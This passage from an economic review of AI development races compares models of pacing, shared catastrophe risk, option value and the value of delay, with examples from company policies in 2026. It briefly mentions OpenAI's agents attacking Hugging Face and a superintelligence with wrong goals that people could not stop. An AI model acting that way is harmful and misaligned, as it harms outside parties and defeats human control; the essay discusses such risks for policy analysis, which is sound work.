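Gan then calculates how fast the laboratories would go and how dangerous the period would be.

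| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

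The 75 percent is an input taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan calls the figure a judgement and treats it as the top of a range. The 18 months come from the same example, and Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend 50 percent on research. The model's own results are the differences between the rows.

By this estimate, the first year of delay reduces risk by 28 percentage points, more than two a month, and the next 39 months reduce it by another 41, about one a month. The unlimited version of the rule is close to a halt, since laboratories would spend less than a thousandth of their computing power on capability research. Amodei's extra year or two is much closer to the capped version.

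Gan's common rule is best for the laboratories, but not necessarily for anyone else. It leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better models, which is a reason to go faster, and the harm a catastrophe would do to people who own no share of a laboratory, which is a reason to go slower.

The argument for a rule is weaker if the starting risk is lower, but it still holds. If racing carries a 25 percent risk, the common rule cuts it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 points compared with 69 at the higher starting risk. A month's delay at racing speed is then worth 1.7 percent, about seven times the common rule's threshold. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent, although the questions do not assume a takeoff at full speed. If the starting risk is below about 12 percent, Gan cannot fit the model to laboratories that spend 50 percent on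 research, because discounting and the safety externality would make them go faster than that even without a prize. The figures are therefore of little use to someone who puts the risk at 5 percent.

Whether the prize or the externality adds more risk matters to governments because the remedies differ. Sharing the winner's profits weakens the prize, whereas liability addresses the externality by making a developer count more of the harm it causes. In Gan's calculations, removing the prize first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, while first making each laboratory count all the danger from its own research lowers it to 33 percent. Either remedy alone reduces the risk substantially because the two causes multiply each other. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 44 percent in the lower-risk case.

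Gan finds that perfect spillovers between rivals would end the race. If every laboratory published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would raise the danger at all of them, including itself. The laboratories would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone making them. Real publication falls well short of this because it is late and incomplete. It also reaches foreign competitors and people who want to misuse the models.

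### When delay does not help

Slowing down reduces risk only if researchers learn enough in the meantime to make training the next model less dangerous. Gan separates the danger of using a powerful model, which grows with every month that people run it, from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. A delay lengthens the time people are exposed to the first danger.

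In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by 64 percent. In an invented example, a laboratory pauses for a year with a model whose hazard is 1 percent a month, and the later stages carry a cumulative hazard of 1.0 before any reduction from research. Without the pause, the probability of catastrophe is 63 percent. If the laboratory learns at Gan's rate during the pause, the probability falls to 35 percent. If it learns nothing, the pause only adds twelve months of exposure, and the probability rises to 67 percent. When Gan sets the rate of learning to zero, the racing laboratories would not slow down, and the common rule would not slow them either.

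The best technical objection to pacing is that researchers may be able to learn what they need only from the next generation of models. Gan assumes that learning would continue at half its normal rate without dedicated computing power, and that stronger models are no better than weaker ones at producing safety knowledge. If the objection is right, researchers would learn less during a long delay than Gan's figures imply.

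### Does shared danger restrain the racers?

AI companies might slow down to protect themselves, since a catastrophe that ruined everyone would ruin them too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find conditions under which they would. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g, slower than the firms' full speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows with its distance from the threshold. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

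A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how the hazard from racing compares with two cut-offs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. In one example, Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which makes the cut-offs 0.5 and 1.

If the hazard is below 0.5, the extra profit from racing is worth the risk, so the firms race. If the hazard is above 1, steady racing is no longer stable, because a firm with a lead would rather slow down for a while, even if its rival never does. The safe months are worth more to it than the lead it gives up. Pacing at the threshold speed is stable when the hazard is above 1.

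Between the cut-offs, either racing or slowing down can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In one example, the hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If its rival will race whatever happens, the leader earns 0.3448 (per unit of its initial profit) by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down, so it races. If the rival will also slow down once it has caught up, the leader does better to wait. Both firms prefer the slower outcome, but neither can reach it alone. In this range, an agreement might hold without penalties because it only has to change what the firms expect.

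Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins an asset worth V if the AI is safe, which has probability π (a different π from Gan's). If it is unsafe, both players lose D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

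Second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines and cancels when a player compares them, so each player wants to be first whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

In an example with invented figures, an AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, deploying it costs $10 billion, and a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion. The players will race to deploy if the prize is worth more than $12.5 billion, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than $262.5 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At a prize of $100 billion, the player who deploys first expects to lose $130 billion and the other expects to lose $200 billion, so both try to be first. If a catastrophe would cost twice as much, the upper limit rises to $512.5 billion but the lower limit stays the same, so the greater danger widens the region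 without deterring either player from racing.

The two models differ mainly in what happens when a firm holds back. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys instead, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster, so holding back protects no one. Tan defends this assumption by pointing out that the race is already under way. But both players in the example would do better if neither deployed, and the comparison leaves out that outcome. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses stops the most advanced AI from getting more dangerous, and a rival that catches up may decide to pause as well. Tan also mentions a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose whether to race before the race begins. In that model, restraint is stable if the shared danger is large enough.

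The gap between what the winner and the runner-up earn also matters. Tan assumes that the runner-up gets almost nothing, while Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms keep earning. So far, the AI market looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's assumption. DeepSeek soon matched OpenAI's o1, and software developers on OpenRouter move quickly to newer models. Tan's assumption could become realistic if AI began to improve itself so fast that a rival a few months behind could not catch up.

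Yet in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms restrain themselves only because a disaster would end their profits. Many accidents would hurt outsiders and leave the company in business, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The self-restraint in the model is therefore weakest where the harm falls mostly on the public. Zuckerberg says liability already makes companies careful, which would address this gap, and Tan also recommends liability, along with sharing the prize. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters.

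Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see a rival's model only after a delay. If safety advances at half of full speed and the delay is six months, a firm that cheats can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. At intermediate levels of danger, a long enough delay makes pacing impossible to sustain, but at the highest levels pacing can survive any delay. As a remedy, they suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which Amodei also proposes.

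Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more information increases danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so learning about a rival can only change how recklessly they start. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can punish cheating by speeding up. Real companies revise their plans every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's model describes them better in this respect.

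### How people behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to such incentives. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

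The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two companies split the points if they tied. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose its earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which its player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

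Two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would earn 68 each, but in the 90 percent group they would lose those points nine times out of ten, for an average of about 7. Players in that group still chose Unsafe often.

Players were not more careful at a 90 percent maximum than at 60 percent, and people with a greater taste for risk did not choose Unsafe more, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted both effects in advance. Players in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, seem to have chosen Unsafe more often than the others, but one caption in the article gives the opposite result.

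They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 1.9 times as high. In an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others, the figure was only 1.3, and chance could not quite be ruled out.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but that result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

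Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so there was no safety externality. The players were reckless with their own money, and the experiment does not show whether they would have been more or less careful with other people's money.

The research on protein structures is better evidence that rivalry itself makes people rush, because Hill and Stein could compare scientists who needed to publish first with others who did not. Their explanation, which also applies outside biology, is that a scientist who keeps working on a project improves it but risks seeing a rival publish first. If another month would add 3 percent to the value of the work but carries a 5 percent chance of losing nearly all of it, the scientist should publish now, whereas if the chance is only 1 percent, the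 scientist should keep working.

Scientists racing to determine protein structures rushed the most promising proteins. The harm was modest, since other scientists could improve a poor structure later. If AI companies behave the same way, they will hurry most over the most powerful models, which most need testing. Haste also contributed to the poor preparation before the Apollo 1 fire, but neither case shows how much competition reduces testing at AI companies.

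### What the companies have done

The companies' own conduct is more direct evidence, although it is hard to interpret. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its "Superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Tan cites these and other departures as signs that companies were trading safety for speed. Researchers who left complained that commercial deadlines took priority. Their complaints show that the trade-off existed at OpenAI, but not how much safety work the company would have done without rivals.

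OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit how far standards can fall, but the clause still makes OpenAI's precautions depend on how the least careful company at the frontier behaves.

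Anthropic had promised to pause if its AI models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whether or not anyone else paused. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause alone. Most of these race models would predict that decision from a company that expects its rivals to continue.

In November, however, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else. By Gan's formula, if a six-week delay carried through in full to the end of the race, it would lower the chance of winning for one of three evenly matched companies from 33 to about 31 percent. A company that cares about safety for its own sake could well accept that. A year-long pause would cut the chance to about 17 percent, which would be much harder for a company acting alone to accept.

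The companies tried to act together on 29 September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta joined President Trump in signing a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord is voluntary. It contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of AI development.

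Gan's model gives a rough estimate of what such an accord can achieve. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk in the main scenario would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The risk would fall further if the laboratories kept to their old speed, but in the model they respond to being safer by raising the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. Under a common rule, the same share for safety would bring the risk down to 4 percent. Gan did not model how well audits work, so the accord could reduce risk more than estimated here by exposing problems early, or less if the auditors are weak.

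Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the prize will remain as large as before. Events in 2026 partly support this. After the attack on Hugging Face, several company heads said they favoured pacing, and one company delayed a model. But the joint document that six of them signed let each company go as fast as it liked.

### The race to the top

Anthropic and others reply that competition can also improve safety. In a "race to the top", a careful company at the frontier develops good precautions, and its rivals copy them because customers, staff and governments come to expect them. The company has to stay near the front, since few people copy a company that is far behind. According to Tan, Amodei reasons that leading in capabilities gives Anthropic more influence over the industry's safety standards.

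There is some evidence that safety practices can spread among competitors. Players in the experiment copied safe choices as well as unsafe ones. Companies can also adopt each other's safety methods, as with other spillovers, and they lose little speed when the precautions take little time or effort.

A precaution that takes months reduces risk much less when only one laboratory adopts it than when all do. When one laboratory in Gan's main scenario slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent. The overall risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. When one laboratory slows only slightly, Gan finds that its rivals slow down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each laboratory keeps even if it loses, where N is the number of laboratories.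 The prize must therefore be more than three times that value with three laboratories, and more than eight times with four. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up.

The argument for staying in front also has a weakness that Tan calls the "saviour premium". A company that thinks its AI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to be first, worth D multiplied by the difference in the two probabilities of safety. In the earlier example, a company that believes it has an 80 percent chance of building a safe AI, against its rival's 70 percent, values winning at $100 billion more. If the belief is correct, the extra haste may be justified, because the world is safer when that company wins. But each company can believe this about itself, and they cannot all be right. If they do all believe it, they will race harder when they think the danger is greater.

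### Who gains from a joint slowdown

A shared rule avoids these problems, but companies that agree to slow down together may also be agreeing to protect their position. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of pacing, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly benefit the companies already in the lead.

There are grounds for suspicion about agreements among leading AI companies. In early August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies and came away with a voluntary framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the rules private and that smaller laboratories were unhappy. The signatories of the September accord will "meet regularly to establish standards", which Gan notes may raise antitrust concerns. American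 law does not forbid competitors from setting standards together, and courts weigh the benefits of qualifying joint work against any harm to competition. Gan suggests keeping agreements about research speed and safety separate from any agreement on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

Under a limit on capability research, a laboratory can use the freed computing power to serve customers, who might get more access to today's models but wait longer for better ones. An ordinary cartel, by contrast, raises prices by selling less. However, Gan's model does not include prices, so it cannot show that customers would be better off.

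How a government writes the rule determines whether newcomers suffer. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, only the leader holds back, and a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it has caught up. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would work similarly and would shrink the leaders' advantage. Requiring the same expensive audit of every company would increase that advantage, because a $50 million audit would take half the annual revenue of a company that earns $100 million but only 0.1% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion.

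## Harms that cannot be undone

The race to lay fibre-optic cable ruined many investors, but people went on using the cable. Investors take such a loss once, while the side benefits continue. No later effort or money could repair a catastrophe that ended civilisation. It would also end the side benefits, including those that have nothing to do with AI.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a technology adds $10 billion a year to a country whose income is otherwise $1,000 billion. Over 25 years it adds $250 billion, and an accident that costs $20 billion leaves most of that gain intact. But a 1 percent chance of losing everything at the outset puts all of the country's income over those years, $25,250 billion, at risk. The expected loss is $252.5 billion, more than the technology adds, even before counting the deaths.

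### The value of waiting

When a decision is irreversible, it can be valuable to keep the choice open until more is known. Economists call this benefit option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in 1974 for land that a government could preserve or develop. Claude Henry applied similar reasoning to a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974), he proved that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

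Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument as a choice over two periods. For an example with invented figures, take a government that can deploy a powerful AI system now or wait one period, and cannot withdraw it afterwards. Deploying now brings in $20 billion in the first period. In the second period, the system has an 80 percent chance of proving safe and bringing in another $100 billion, and a 20 percent chance of proving harmful and costing $200 billion. The expected values, in billions of dollars, are:

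Deploy now: 20 + (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 200) = 60

Wait, learn nothing, then deploy: (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 200) = 40

Wait, learn the truth, then deploy only if safe: 0.8 × 100 = 80

If a government would learn nothing by waiting, deploying now beats deploying later by $20 billion on average. But if it will find out in the meantime whether the system is safe, waiting is better. The option value, which is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, is $40 billion, while the delay loses $20 billion in benefits.

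This result holds only if deployment is irreversible. If the government could withdraw a harmful system before the second period, deploying now would be worth $20 billion + $80 billion = $100 billion, and waiting would be a mistake. The option to wait is worth less to a laboratory in a race, because a rival may deploy in the meantime.

### Learning while waiting

The OECD gives uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more as the three conditions for this kind of option value. For AI, the third condition is the most open to dispute. In the example, waiting is better only if the government has more than a 50 percent chance of learning the truth in time.

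Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers the opposite case, in which regulators discover AI's harms by seeing people use it. Faster adoption then generally helps, because regulators learn of the harms sooner and can react. This is a good argument about harms that people can correct, but it is much weaker for a harm that is already permanent when someone discovers it, although limited use could still give an early warning.

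A second paper by Li Gan, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), estimates how much researchers would have to learn to keep the hazard below about 1 percent a month without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. A longer delay might let a rival catch up. Without safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the cap. If a laboratory used all its computing power for safety research, it would halve the hazard every 2.9 months and need about 17 months to comply. Development could last at most 30 months, so the laboratory could meet both limits only if safety research were at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes in this scenario. It might have to be more productive than that, because development needs computing power too.

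Gan prefers to do the safety research first and then follow the original schedule, starting later. Computing power grows quickly, so a laboratory that starts a year late can keep to its old pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. In one version of the plan, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. These figures assume that safety research is just productive enough for that plan to work. Nobody has measured how productive safety research actually is, so nobody knows whether waiting a year would be enough.

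### Adopting slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend the argument to a technology that many industries could adopt. In their model, each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have harmful uses. If it does, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. One of their examples is secondary education, where it may be impossible to remove language models even if they prove to harm learning.

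People in the model start out believing that a disaster may be coming, and become more optimistic as time passes without one. Suppose they put the probability at 20 percent and think that a coming disaster would have a 10 percent chance of striking in any given year. The risk in the first year is 2 percent. An industry that has a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back, and would then lose $300 billion, faces an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $300 billion = $3 billion that year. It should adopt the technology only if it gains more than that. After ten years without a disaster, the belief falls to about 8 percent and the gain it needs to about $1.2 billion, provided the possible loss has not grown. It is therefore best to adopt the technology in the safest industries first and speed up adoption later.

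A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the possible loss grows as the technology improves. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should often be slower when a technology improves faster, as long as the damage is large and rises in proportion to what the technology can do. Rapid improvement also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less by comparison.

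Private firms bear only part of the damage and may therefore adopt the technology too early. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ between industries or, failing that, a ban in the most dangerous industries until the risk looks low. They assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many industries have adopted the technology, an assumption Gans rejects. Their rules apply to the use of AI, so they would not remove the danger of training more powerful models.

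### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year. He starts from an estimate that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent each year but carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. Another year of AI then brings a gain of 10 percent of consumption and an expected loss worth 6 percent, so people should continue. As they get richer, they value an extra year of life more relative to what they consume. When they value it at ten times their annual consumption, the gain and the loss are equal, and they should stop.

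How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists measure by γ (gamma). If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People then continue for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much, and run a total risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. If γ is 2, they stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by only 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. If γ is 3, they stop at a total risk of 2 percent. If the risk is 2 percent a year, nobody in these examples should start, because the expected loss in the first year is 12 percent and the gain is only 10.

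In a second version, society either accepts a single risk at the start and gets AI permanently, or does without it and grows at 2 percent a year. The largest risks worth accepting are:

| How fast extra consumption loses its appeal | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
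| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) summarised the cutoff for growth alone as "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3, but in the table only the cutoff for a γ of 3 is that low.

Infinite consumption is worth little in the lower rows because well-being has a ceiling. On a scale where death is 0 and an average American life today is 6, no amount of consumption can raise well-being above 7 if γ is 2. A society with no other prospect of growth would accept a one-in-seven risk to reach that ceiling immediately. But once Jones allows for discounting, ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, so the cutoff is one in fourteen, or 7.1 percent.

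Extra years of life have no such ceiling in the model. Halving the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones also discounts the future at 1 percent a year, so the value of the future rises from 1/0.02 = 50 to 1/0.015 = 67. Because 50 is about three quarters of 67, people would accept a risk of about 25 percent for longer lives alone.

These cutoffs compare AI with no AI, whereas a race may only bring the same AI sooner. A rough calculation from Jones's figures for a γ of 2 and a halved death rate shows that getting AI one year earlier is worth about 0.6 percentage points of extra risk. Someone who would accept a 29 percent risk to have AI at all should therefore wait a year if waiting would lower the risk by one percentage point.

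In *'The AI Dilemma'*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's first model to include ordinary growth while AI is off. In one case, this cut the optimal length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15. Jones also left out safety research, and acknowledged that it might be best to delay AI until the risk has fallen. He treated a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, although many would consider extinction worse.

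### The lives lost to delay

Waiting also does irreversible harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and a cure that arrives next year will not help them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his case for speed on these deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise be fatal.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

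In practice, governments and companies can also launch later, when the risk is lower. Bostrom gives the wait that maximises life expectancy as

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 percent, to match the 40 years, and m₁ at 0.07 percent. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes about 2 percentage points of risk. But 2.5 percent of people die in that year, four fifths of whom would have survived a launch, so the loss is also about 2 points. The best wait is only eight months. It rises to 9.4 years if the initial risk is 50 percent, and falls to zero if it is 5 percent.

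The 2.5 percent figure overstates the harm of short delays. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year. With that rate, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about eleven years instead of eight months. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but it would still be years.

Bostrom also argues that a pause is most useful late, when researchers can study a finished system before its developer deploys it widely. He therefore favours moving quickly towards artificial general intelligence and then, in many scenarios, pausing for months or a few years. A race may help developers move quickly, but it makes pausing harder because, as Bostrom notes, a leading developer can pause alone only until its rivals catch up.

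A badly planned pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If algorithms and chips kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent, which would be an irreversible loss if AI would have greatly extended people's lives. Bostrom's paper does not recommend a particular policy, but the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads it as an argument for acceleration and, in *Full speed ahead*, calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

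### Passing through danger faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress can make humanity's long-term survival more likely. If existing technology is already dangerous, halting progress leaves people in danger, and better technology may be the only way to end that danger. Suppose a civilisation has to pass through a stage where the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is about 10 percent, but if faster progress shortens it to 50 years, the total risk is about 5 percent.

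They add that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. The yearly risk may therefore rise before it falls, and growth makes the safer period arrive sooner. In their simulation, today's risk is about 0.1 percent a year and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

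The argument works best if the danger comes from having a technology, and speed may not help if the danger comes from developing it. For example, ten experiments with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each carry a total risk of almost 10 percent, whether they take ten years or fifty. If doing several at once makes each more dangerous, going faster raises the total. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still find that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero and may be high, if some risky technology already exists.

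Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that protective technology speeds up along with the dangerous kind, or that policy compensates if it doesn't. Suppose that each new generation of AI doubles the danger and that safety researchers halve it every year. The danger stays level if one generation arrives each year, but doubles every year if two do. They accept that a sufficiently severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

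A race may be such a failure. In a 2019 forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early draft, one critic objected that fear of conquest can make countries build dangerous technology however rich they are. If so, getting richer will not make rivals more careful until they trust one another or can check what the other is doing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore give a good reason to welcome progress in general, but a much weaker one to welcome a race that speeds up AI capabilities more than safety.

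### Counting future generations

Bostrom considers only people alive now and leaves the interests of later generations to future work. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, he adds that it does not present his all-things-considered view. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if they made extinction less likely.

This choice greatly affects the best time to launch. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would replace the death rate in Bostrom's formula with the risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, and safe AI would remove it, the eight-month wait becomes 29 years. The wait is still finite because the other dangers continue in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also weighs the danger from AI against other extinction risks, and finds that accepting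 an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

Counting future people does not always favour caution. When Jones gives the future more weight, the largest acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if γ is 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the largest acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed and longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also care about the long-term future, and disagree with advocates of delay mainly about whether slower progress would make that future safer.

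### What a clean record shows

The fact that no past technology race has ended civilisation is weak evidence that such races are safe, because if one had, nobody would be here to study it. If 1,000 civilisations each ran four races, with a 10 percent chance of destruction in every race, about 656 would survive. Historians in all 656 would find that no race had ended their civilisation, just as they would if the races had been harmless.

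Philosophers disagree about how far to correct for this survivorship effect, since survival is also more likely in a safe world. But the correction makes little difference here because the record is short. Of the races behind radar, the atomic bomb, Apollo and fibre-optic cable, only the nuclear one could plausibly have ended civilisation. Suppose someone began by thinking it equally likely that the nuclear race carried a 1 percent or a 20 percent risk of doing so. The chance of survival would be 99 percent in the first case and 80 percent in the second. Even without any correction, the fact that civilisation survived would lower the probability of the higher risk only from 50 to 45 percent.

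Close calls such as the Cuban missile crisis are more informative, because they leave witnesses. Evidence that does not depend on human survival also helps. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based partly on how long other mammal species have survived, that natural disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in a given year. There is no similar record of other civilisations that built nuclear weapons or advanced AI.

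### Degrees of permanence

Extinction is the only possible harm from AI that is certain to be permanent. A lasting loss of control over AI comes close. Bostrom notes that some people might survive a superintelligence with the wrong goals, but could recover only by stopping a system more capable than themselves. Mistakes in an AI's values could also become permanent. Growiec and Prettner warn in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that if developers lock in those values before anyone recognises a danger, the AI may underestimate that danger and fail to respond.

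Entrenched power is harder to classify as irreversible, because dictatorships have so far ended through revolts, lost wars, and rulers' deaths. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a "world in chains", in which a global regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. Such a regime would have no foreign enemies, and AI might let it rule without soldiers who could change sides. A race might lead to this outcome by giving one company or government overwhelming power, while a slowdown that bound only democracies could do so by letting an authoritarian state win. Bostrom also warns that the system for enforcing a global pause could become oppressive.

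The spread of dangerous AI, or proliferation, is irreversible in a narrower sense. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them widely, but people can often limit the damage by repairing software or developing vaccines. Jones observes that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are rare, and asks what would happen if everyone had one. A developer that keeps its weights private for now can still publish them next year, after defenders have had time to prepare.

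## Adding up benefits and risks: a worked example

Premise 4 of the argument for racing is that the benefits exceed the harm racing adds. Testing this requires measuring higher incomes, earlier cures and a chance of catastrophe in the same unit. Officials who set rules on road safety or air pollution use the value of a statistical life, which converts small changes in the risk of death into money. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

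Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million, a standard figure for American agencies. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than America's annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

### The break-even risk

The largest added risk at which a race is still worth having is:

Break-even added risk = value per person of earlier arrival ÷ value of a statistical life

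The added risk is the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone if companies race, minus the chance under the best feasible alternative.

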